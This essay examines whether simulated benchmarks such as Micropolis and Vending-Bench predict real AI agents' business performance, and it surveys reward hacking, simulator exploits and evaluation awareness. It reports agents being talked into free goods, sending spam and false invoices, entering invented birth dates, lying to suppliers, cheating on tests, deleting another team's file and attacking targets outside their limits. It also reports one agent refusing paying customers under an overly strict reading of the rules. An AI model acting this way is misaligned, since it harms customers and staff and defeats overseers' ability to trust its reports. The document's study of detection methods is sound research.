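Quast, in *a perfect simcity*, used the game's source code to design cities that score between 937 and 949.5. They have 12,000 to 18,000 inhabitants, a 1 per cent tax, no fire service and, in four of the five cities, no police. Their roads don't connect, because a house needs only a piece of road or rail beside it. They also have too few homes for the available jobs. In the version Quast used, the unemployment problem is

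255 × (residents / (8 × jobs) − 1),

which becomes negative when workers are scarce. If residents fill only five-eighths of the jobs, the value is about −96, which adds 128 points to the score. Quast compares this with Forrester's city model, whose results also favoured less housing.

The choice of target matters just as much. Quast's largest city has a displayed population of 709,405 but scores only 467. An agent could rank first on one of these measures and near the bottom on the other, and neither ranking would help much in deciding which agent a real city should consult.

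A high score can still show that an agent can carry out a long plan, keep a budget and arrange objects on a map, all of which are difficult for many language models. In the *Show HN* launch discussion, Dunn says that language models scatter buildings at random and handle power lines poorly. He reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did better than an OpenAI model released at about the same time, but adds that his prompting wasn't very scientific. A comparison with one mayor per model also can't separate ability from luck with the map.

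Even a reliable ranking wouldn't show how the agents got their scores. Dunn had given them advice based on old guides to the game, so an agent may do well by following it. Random search can also improve a score without any knowledge of cities. One of Dunn's mayors is a program rather than a language model. It randomly changes 26 settings, such as the tax rate and the ratio of homes to shops and factories, and keeps the changes if the next city scores higher. After about 250 cities, it had settled on six residential zones for each commercial and industrial one, a tax of 6 per cent, and starting to build in the upper left of the map.

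*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses Micropolis to test how well language models forecast the population, traffic, pollution, crime and land value of 15 simulated cities. It compares their forecasts with the results of running each city many times. Nobody can rerun a real city to find out how likely each outcome was, so here the simulator allows a fairer test of forecasting than the world does. But the test measures how well a model predicts Micropolis, including unrealistic rules such as the one that lets a neighbourhood grow beside a road that leads nowhere.

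## Simulated businesses and real ones

Language models that play Micropolis can't be tested on a real city, but letting a model run a real vending machine is less risky. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has run both simulated and real vending machines since 2025. It later added a shop, a café and a set of online businesses. These cases show how simulated and real commerce differ, although no agent ran the same business in both settings.

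### How the simulator produces a year of trade

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the first version of the simulator. An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a machine with twelve slots. It finds wholesalers through a web search and orders from them by email. The agent instructs a second program, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine, set the prices and collect the cash.

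A formula simulates the customers. For each product, GPT-4o generates a reference price, a daily sales figure and an elasticity, the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1 per cent. Suppose a can of cola has a reference price of $2.00, sales of 10 cans a day and an elasticity of −1.5. A price of $2.40 is 20 per cent above the reference, so sales fall by 30 per cent, to 7 cans. The program then adjusts this number for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the range of products (too many options can cut sales by up to half). Finally, it adds random noise and rounds the result, which can't exceed the stock in the machine.

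GPT-4o also simulates the suppliers. When the agent writes to a real wholesaler, GPT-4o writes the reply using facts about the company found through an online search. The goods arrive a few days after the agent orders them.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts one simulated year but ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs per model, whereas the first version also counted unsold stock. Sales still depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week, but buying is harder. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and even honest ones expect the agent to bargain. Deliveries can arrive late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders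 than in the first version.

### What the simulated profits mean

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) added three models, each with six runs instead of five. The table shows the eight highest averages as of 24 September.

| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
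| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | $9,047 |

The order in the middle of the table is uncertain. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are $245 apart, far less than the margins the leaderboard gives for them, which are $2,094 and $1,181. A change in the simulated setting can also affect the order. Andon Labs had the three new models' machines compete for customers at the same location. GPT-6 Sol stayed well ahead, but Opus 5.5 finished $164 ahead of Grok 4.7, after trailing it by $1,302 when each model traded alone. The competition ran for only four games, so the reversal may be due to chance.

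Neither version shows clearly how well a person would do. In the first, one person with no knowledge of the task played for five hours and finished with $844 after 67 simulated days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini $907, but the models could run for longer, which gave them more time to sell. One o3-mini run lasted 222 days. For the second version, the research group Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in a year. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that, but the $63,000 is an estimate, not the result of a person playing the whole year.

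A final balance also shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed, as *AutoVend* (2026) points out in a review of benchmarks that simulate online shops, a supermarket and vending machines. Two agents might finish with the same balance, one by bargaining well with suppliers and the other by setting good prices. In a real shop with fixed wholesale prices, the first would lose its advantage.

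### Office shops run by Claude

In early 2025, Anthropic let an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month as part of *Project Vend*. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and chose the stock and prices. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, so even this real shop had a partly simulated supply chain.

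The shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods through the office chat. One of them questioned the 25 per cent staff discount, since almost all customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but resumed offering them within days.

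Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model, had more than quadrupled its starting money in the simulator. The simulated customers couldn't have talked it into a discount, because a formula that responds to prices determined their purchases and they never sent messages.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent, Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. But Anthropic had changed much more than the model. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and could collect payment before ordering. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

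Anthropic added a second agent as Claudius's manager, a change that may have done harm. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite the manager.

Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the setups from both phases in their newsroom. The *Journal* reported that one of them used a fake company document and fake board minutes to persuade the agent that its board had suspended all profit-making sales. The reporters eventually got the machine's entire stock for free and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

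Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by agents using six language models, in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. By August 2025 the machines had sold a little over $14,000 of goods in total, but none had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened. One agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000.

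The customers at these offices were unusual too. At most sites, people tried to trick the agent several times a day, and Andon Labs acknowledges that this made the trials somewhat less realistic. Customers at a railway station would have less time and less reason to argue with a vending machine, so the office trials probably overstate how much persuasion would cost an ordinary business. Performance may also have improved since then. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better than the agent now running Anthropic's machine, but he is a founder judging his own product, and published accounts would be stronger evidence.

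### A shop and a café with employees

Andon Labs next gave agents larger premises and human staff. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and left the rest to an agent called Luna, which advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna also controls stock, prices and dealings with suppliers, while human attendants serve customers and fill the shelves. In September 2026, five months after Axios' visit, another reporter found no customers in the shop, which was losing money fast, according to Slashdot. A single visit can't show how many people usually come, but the losses suggest that the shop has too few customers.

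The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which at first used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Within about a month, the café had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 of food and drink, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Some of the money paid for setting up the café, much of which Mona handled well. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

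Mona was worse at daily purchasing. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and it sometimes ordered too much bread or ordered it too late. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

Demand at the café also changed in a way that a vending simulator might not model. Soon after it opened, 50 to 80 curious customers came each day, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. By November, customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti (2026), *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because a group of customers may make one purchase, and Andon Labs had also changed the model. But the simplest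 explanation is that people came to see an AI café once and didn't come back. Vending-Bench 2 varies demand with the season and the weather, but its description doesn't mention demand falling as novelty wears off.

Tuutti found that on many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Vending-Bench 2 reports the cost of running each model separately and doesn't deduct it from the final balance, which it uses as the score.

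An agent running a real business also has to manage people. A barista complained that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. The worker in Vending-Bench is a program that carries out instructions, so an agent can't lose money there by treating staff badly. The café doesn't show how an agent would behave as an unsupervised employer either, since Andon Labs would have stepped in if Mona had offered poor pay, according to one of the company's employees.

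### Fifteen companies in 77 hours

On 5 December 2026, Andon Labs published a test in which agents had to invent a business as well as run it. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies, with $1,000 for each. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting and email. They had 77 hours to make a profit from real customers (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours. The table's results for each company come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

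| Model | Sales | Loss of each company ($) | Average loss ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | 18, 30, 64, 81, 254 | 89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | 95, 104, 134, 177, 503 | 203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | 130, 265, 273, 303, 311 | 256 |

All 15 companies lost money, and Astra, the model that sold nothing, came first. It spent only $65 per company on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to pay. Andon Labs said that Astra had won by calculating that inaction was the most profitable strategy. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report by 新智元, adds that Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data.

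In the real contest, an agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three models. Vending-Bench 2, however, penalizes inactivity by charging $2 a day, which uses up an idle agent's $500 after 250 days.

Fable came closer to a working business than its second place suggests. It took in $698, and 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something. Faisal gives about 4 per cent as typical for businesses run by people. At that rate, the same clicks would have brought about 26 sales instead of 11, and about $940 more revenue at the same average price. That would have almost cancelled Fable's total loss of $1,013, if the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. Half of that loss came from one company that sold printed funeral programmes. Each model had so few companies that one bad idea can decide the ranking.

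The contest also lasted 77 hours, which is very short for a new company. All 12 sales came through Google Ads, and ads can bring in customers after the contest has ended. The results therefore include the full cost of the advertising but may miss some of the sales it produced.

An Astra model did best in the real-world comparison, and an earlier one leads the Vending-Bench 2 table, but this match is weak evidence that the simulator predicts real results. The earlier model leads the table because it earned the most, while the real-world winner lost less money than the others. With only three models, a random guess would also pick the winner one time in three.

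One model in the Vending-Bench 2 table, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran a real business. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the company gave the model a phone app with 61 users, a computer and $350, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the agent had $250.50 left. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, presumably because that figure includes the cost of running the model. The agent's changes to the app's code were sound, but it spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

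In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs then gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible. None of them earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so much unsolicited email that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, which Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled. Muse was idle for over 40 hours straight.

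None of these cases is a paired trial. Starting a company in three days requires an idea, a website and a way to find customers, while the simulated vending machine comes with a location and a steady demand for snacks. An agent could run a shop well and still be bad at starting a company. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure with the app shows that its simulated score of $9,619 is a poor guide to success in business generally, but not that the score is wrong as a forecast for a real vending machine.

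### Failures that the simulator did and did not show

Some of the real failures had appeared in the simulator first. Every model in the first Vending-Bench had runs that went off course. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet believed its orders had arrived when they hadn't, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When it was still charged the $2 fee, it tried to contact the FBI. At one of the real sites, customers were asking for refunds that only Andon Labs' staff could issue, and the staff were slow to respond. The managing agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, filled its notes with talk of a "nuclear payment" apocalypse and created many useless tasks. In both cases, the agent treated an ordinary delay as a catastrophe and stopped doing useful work.

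Mona's poor stock control also had a precedent in the simulator. In its most profitable run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products instead of using those in storage, much as Mona later bought supplies the café didn't need. Andon Labs' staff suspect that Mona forgot old orders because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Backlund and Petersson, however, found no clear link between breakdowns in the simulator and when the model reached this limit. Both may be right, since forgetting an order is a different fault from abandoning a business, and more memory might fix only the forgetting.

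The simulator also showed signs of the inactivity and poor pricing seen in real businesses. The o3-mini model spent long periods only waiting for the next day, as Muse did with real money. In version 2, the best models work steadily all year and get good prices by bargaining or finding cheaper suppliers. Weak models lose money on their purchases, as Claudius did with its metal cubes.

Other failures couldn't appear in the first version because it didn't simulate the situations in which they happen. Its customers couldn't forge documents. GPT-4o gave every product a sales figure, so the agent never had to find out whether anyone wanted to buy from it. The agent also never had to open accounts with other companies. In the 77-hour contest, Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf, and Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable refused to give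 a false date. An agent has to get through such forms to advertise or take payments, and a simulator without them can't show which models will get stuck or break the rules.

Andon Labs built some of its experience with real machines into version 2, including difficult suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. Even the simulated employer, Vendings and Stuff, has the name that Claudius chose for its shop. These additions make the test harder and probably more realistic, but they don't count as predictions because they were copied from what had already happened. The café and the San Francisco shop are fairer tests of version 2 because they opened later. The description of version 2 doesn't cover their trouble with staff and missing customers.

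Simulating a kind of failure that happens in real businesses can also distort the ranking of agents if theAI encounters it at the wrong rate. Suppose one in five simulated suppliers cheats, but only one in a hundred real ones does. An agent that spends days checking every supplier would do well in the simulator but would mostly waste time on a real site. The agents' conduct is also hard to interpret, since some of the newest models lied to simulated suppliers but may not have thought the suppliers were real.

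### What a paired trial would need

A paired trial should start with a real vending machine that already has customers. Before the trial, the developers would fit the simulator's demand to the machine's past sales and publish their forecasts. The same model, with the same instructions, tools and starting money, would then run the real machine and the simulated one for a year, buying from real wholesalers for the real machine. Staff would restock the machine when asked but give no business advice, because the kind of help Andon Labs gave its office agents would make the agent's work look better than it was. The machine should be in a place where few people try to trick the agent for fun.

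One machine per model would not be enough. Suppose the final balances of one model vary between real sites with a standard deviation of $2,000. With n machines for each of two models, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

2,000 × √(2/n) dollars.

Each model would need 32 machines for a real difference of $1,000 to be twice the standard error. Letting the models swap machines every few weeks in random order would reduce the number of machines needed, because all the models would trade at the same sites. But each would also inherit the previous model's stock, prices and annoyed customers.

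Andon Labs could test one part of the simulator much sooner and without an agent. It could raise the price of a drink by 20 per cent on randomly chosen days at its existing machines and compare the fall in sales with the formula's prediction. For the cola in the earlier example, the formula predicts a fall of 30 per cent. If real sales fell by only 10 per cent, agents that charge high prices would do better in reality than their simulated scores suggest, and the agents' ranking could change.

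## Agents that exploit simulator artifacts

If the simulated customers in Vending-Bench tolerated high prices better than real customers do, an agent could raise its score by overcharging them. It would be exploiting a simulator artifact, which is a bug or simplification in the simulator that has no counterpart in the real setting. The robots that learned to slide along Habitat's walls also exploited an artifact. An agent can do this without intending to cheat, because training tries many behaviours and keeps the ones that score highest, whatever the reason.

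### A catalogue of exploits

Many of the oldest cases come from digital evolution, in which a program randomly changes a set of candidates, copies the ones that score best, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 surprising results from researchers in this field. The table sorts some of the exploits among them by the kind of flaw.

| Flaw | What the researchers wanted | What scored well instead |
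|---|---|---|
| Physics error | Creatures that swim | Twitching small body parts, which turned calculation errors into speed |
| Physics error | Soft robots that move over the ground | Tiny bodies that sank into the ground and bounced out |
| Physics error | Gentle brakes for landing aircraft | Forces too large for the computer to store, which it recorded as zero |
| Game bug | Characters that walk around walls | A wiggle that carried them up the walls |
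| Scoring rule | Creatures that jump | Tall bodies that toppled over and swung their feet into the air |
| Scoring rule | A repaired sorting program | A program that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted |
| Omitted constraint | A better lens system | A design with a lens over 20 metres thick |

The soft robots exploited a shortcut that saved computing time. The simulator used larger time steps for bodies made of fewer cells, so the search favoured very small bodies. In one large step, the bottom of such a body could enter the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the body back up, which gave it energy it should not have had, and the robots moved across the ground by vibrating.

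An omitted constraint is a cost or limit left out of a simulator that works as designed. The lens system met the formal specification and performed twice as well as the best earlier designs, but the specification didn't limit the thickness of the glass.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

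Google DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's behaviour as a fault in reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal. Such rewards are safe if they depend only on a change in some measure of progress, Φ. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is the distance covered along the course and γ is 1, a boat that circles back to its starting point loses all the bonus it gained on the way.

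Another agent exploited a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player hops between platforms. *Back to Basics* (2018) used a form of digital evolution to train the agent, which completed the first level in an unusual sequence. The game then failed to move on to the next level, and the platforms blinked while the agent wandered about collecting points. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the best known score for an AI agent from about 24,000 to nearly a million, and that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

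In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to jump in, and the hiders soon learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the area. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort.

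This "box surfing" worked because an agent moved by applying a force to itself, even when it wasn't touching the ground. If it held the box beneath it, the box moved too. A person standing on a box can't do this because there is nothing outside the box to push against. The hiders responded by locking every box before building a fort, so the artifact changed their behavior too.

### Flaws in the grader and flaws in the world

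Box surfing depends on a flaw in the simulated world, because the same action would have a different result in reality. The boat's behaviour depends on a flaw in the grader, the part of a benchmark that turns events into a score. A real boat could also circle a lagoon, but that wouldn't count as winning a race. Exploits of the simulated world usually stop working outside the simulator, but exploits of the grader may work just as well in real use, where an agent can pass a company's automatic checks without doing the job.

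A grader flaw can also corrupt the scores of agents that don't exploit it. Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair experiment in which a candidate program deleted the files containing the correct answers. The grader then gave perfect scores to that program and to the other candidates.

Such flaws are still common in benchmarks for language-model agents. In 2026, researchers at Berkeley's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence audited eight of the most influential benchmarks with an agent built to exploit them. It scored 100 per cent on five and about 100 per cent on a sixth, according to R&D World. The researchers attribute this mainly to poor separation between the agent and the test, a more general problem than bugs in the scoring code. The audit shows that an agent can get a perfect score without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, but not that any model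 on the public rankings got its score this way.

Grading errors can also make agents look worse than they are. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang reports that OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, underestimated agents' success by 28 percentage points because it relied partly on outdated versions of websites and marked correct actions as wrong.

The testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

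| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The large differences between models are clear, but models with similar rates can't be ranked reliably. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than grader flaws. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. As with the lens that was too thick, the agent met the stated goal but caused a problem that the goal didn't cover.

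Differences this large could change a benchmark's ranking. Suppose agent A completes 60 of 100 tasks and never cheats, while agent B completes 50 and cheats undetected on 15 of the rest. B scores 65 and ranks first, although A would complete more real work.

### Why stronger search finds more artifacts

The more behaviours a search tries, the more likely it is to find a rare one that exploits an artifact. If one candidate in a million does so, the probability of finding at least one among n random candidates is

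1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ.

This is about 1 per cent for 10,000 candidates, 63 per cent for a million and over 99.99 per cent for ten million. Training isn't random, though, and can strengthen an exploit step by step if a weak version already earns points, as with creatures that gain speed by twitching. Some exploits still take a long time to appear. If Baker and colleagues had stopped after 300 million games, they would have seen no box surfing and might have concluded that the movement rule was harmless.

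An agent's simulated score can rise while its real-world performance falls. Suppose the best policies after one, two and three weeks of training score 70, 76 and 78, both in the simulator and in reality. In the fourth week, training produces a policy that exploits a simulator artifact and scores 95 in the simulator but 30 in reality. This goes beyond the optimizer's curse, because training itself widens the gap between simulated and real scores.

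*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested this pattern with nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments. The researchers trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the intended one. In the traffic environment, for example, the intended reward might combine short journeys with gentle acceleration, while the flawed version gives the two the wrong weights. The intended score dropped in five of the nine cases, so a flawed reward doesn't always do harm. But in four cases, behaviour changed suddenly as the networks grew larger, so testing a small agent may not reveal how a larger one will behave.

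*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), analysed the institute's hacking tests, in which models must find a hidden code without breaking set rules. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, but the rate had no clear relationship with capability. AISI concludes that training methods, including efforts to make models behave well, have a substantial effect on cheating. Gray Swan's figures fit this, since Opus 5.5 cheated less often than the older Opus 5.

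The two findings are compatible. Evolution and reinforcement learning directly increase a score in the simulator under test, whereas a language model's behavior has usually been shaped by training before it is tested on the benchmark. A more capable model can find more loopholes, but its training affects whether it uses them. AISI also counted attempts rather than successes, and a more capable model could succeed more often or do more damage even at the same rate of attempts.

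### What an exploit reveals about the agent

An exploit makes a score less useful as a measure of ability, but it may also show that the agent takes routes to its goal that nobody intended. Sometimes that is an advantage. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for ways a simulated six-legged robot could walk without its feet touching the ground. The researchers thought this was impossible, but the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 cases from more recent AI research and argues that the same kind of search produces both harmful exploits and scientific discoveries.

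For agents trained in a single simulator, the tendency to exploit artifacts is mostly a property of the training method. The CoastRunners agent could only steer a boat in one game, so its circling doesn't help predict how it would behave elsewhere. It does suggest that another agent trained with a carelessly designed reward may find another loophole. A language model is different because the same model is tested in the simulator and later used for real work, and it may behave similarly in both.

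Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that cheating can carry over from one task to another. Agents first saw either a teammate's cheat that had been accepted or an empty record of earlier work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of the others. This is good evidence that a recent example affects the next task, but both tasks were part of an experiment, so it doesn't show that a model that cheats in a benchmark will cheat in an office. Faisal mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 that found a longer-lasting effect, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

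Reports from real use are plentiful but hard to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, which means satisfying a check without doing the task properly. Nobody has verified the complaints, and without knowing how many tasks each model performed, readers can't calculate its rate of reward hacking or compare that with its rate in tests.

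During cybersecurity tests in 2026, several models attacked real targets outside the tests' limits. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) then found similar behavior in fully simulated tests, more often from GPT-6 Astra than from two earlier OpenAI models. The similarity suggests that such simulations can reproduce real failures. But AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and the models in the real incidents had also been told to complete a security test, so neither result shows how often models do this in ordinary work.

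A better test would put the same harmless loophole in a benchmark and in a company's routine work, then record how often each of several models uses it in each setting. The results would show whether the benchmark predicts which models cheat most, how often they cheat, or neither. The loophole would have to be equally tempting in both settings, and the company would need to record every opportunity to use it as well as every use.

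### Detecting an exploit

Running a policy in a second simulator is a direct check for flaws in the first. This works better than replaying the policy's recorded actions, because small differences in timing can soon make recorded actions useless even for a sound policy. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested policies this way after training them in 33 versions of a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot moves. Eighteen of these were copies of the original network with a little extra training on data from the second simulator. All 18 predicted the robot's movements better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed in the second simulator, a problem that checking prediction accuracy would have missed.

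The failures don't prove that the policies exploited the network, because ordinary prediction errors can also make a robot fall. Singh had no real robot, and the second simulator may also have been wrong in places. As with the traffic simulators, a flaw that both programs share goes unnoticed. Box surfing, for example, would work in any simulator with the same movement rule.

Changing the starting conditions or the simulator's parameters can reveal an exploit that depends on an exact sequence of events. In *Back to Basics*, the Q\*bert agent got a low score in 22 of 30 runs that began slightly differently. At that rate, five runs would have about a 21 per cent chance of never triggering the bug, so a check needs many runs. To check for physics errors, a developer can shorten the time step. A sound way of walking should hardly change, while the soft robots should stop bouncing out of the ground.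 These checks miss exploits that still work after the changes, such as circling in the lagoon, and may flag a legitimate policy that is fragile.

Watching what the agent does is the simplest way to find a grader flaw. Anyone who sees the burning boat going in circles can tell that it isn't racing. But people can't watch millions of runs, and a subtle physics error may look normal. AISI uses a language model to search its test records, and treats the result as a minimum because the model may miss cases. Asking the agent is also unreliable, since models described their own cheating as wrong less than half of the time when AISI asked about it. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

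*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on such judgements by building known loopholes into a set of computer tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted loopholes, but not of how often they use any the developers overlooked.

Developers can also check quantities that the simulator should conserve. For a creature swimming in still water, the check is

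energy at the end − energy at the start ≤ work done by its joints.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends automatic checks that the quantities in a simulator balance. In a simulated shop, the final cash must equal the starting cash plus sales minus spending. In a traffic simulator, every vehicle that enters must either leave or still be on the road. A simulated creature that gains speed from calculation errors fails this kind of check. The paper also recommends trial runs of simple policies, including one that does nothing. If such a policy gets an impossible result, the simulator is wrong.

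These checks can't find flaws that leave the totals balanced. A shop whose customers accept absurd prices still records every dollar correctly. Box surfing could pass the energy check because the program would count the force that moves the agent as legitimate work. Consistency checks also gave mixed results in Singh's audit. One, which compared the predicted changes in the robot's joint angles with the predicted joint speeds, helped rank some groups of simulators but didn't work as an alarm while a simulator was running.

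Developers can also search for exploits before using a simulator for scoring, as the Berkeley researchers did with graders. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) applies the idea to simulators that learn from data. Its method trains the simulator against an opposing policy that looks for errors that would earn an unrealistically high score, rather than training only for accurate next-step predictions. Such a search can miss exploits that a later, stronger agent finds, and repairing the simulator may still leave others. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists whose energy model let a search place every carbon atom at the same point. After the physicists corrected the model, the next search found a result that broke a different physical law.

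## Agents that recognise or misjudge a simulation

Even a simulator without bugs gives a misleading score if the agent acts differently because it judges its surroundings to be simulated. Traffic and land-use models may represent drivers or households inaccurately, but they don't have this problem because their simulated people can't detect the simulation. Language models, however, are trained on text about benchmarks and can often recognise one.

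An agent has evaluation awareness if it recognises that it is in a test or a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, AISI, 2026) treats the belief that it is being tested separately from the belief that it is in a simulation, because the two can bias a result in opposite directions. An agent may behave better than usual if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, but worse if it thinks the people around it are simulated and so cannot be hurt.

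Suppose an agent misbehaves in a share m₁ of the runs in which it thinks the setting is simulated, and in a share m₂ of the others. If it thinks so in a share p of runs in the simulator and a share q of runs in reality, and nothing else differs, then

simulated rate − real rate = (p − q)(m₁ − m₂).

With p = 0.9, q = 0.01, m₁ = 30 per cent and m₂ = 5 per cent, the simulated rate is about 22 percentage points too high. If m₁ and m₂ are swapped, it is about 22 points too low. If they are equal, recognising the simulator does not make the forecast less accurate.

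### Recognising a test and acting on it

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked nine models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench*, by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), reports that the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. It also repeats the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Those models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest.

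These scores measure how well models recognise a test when asked, so they probably overstate how often models notice one unprompted. The mix of transcripts may also have raised the scores. Most of the tests were short questions, while much of the real use was long coding sessions, so a model could score well partly by telling exam questions from programming.

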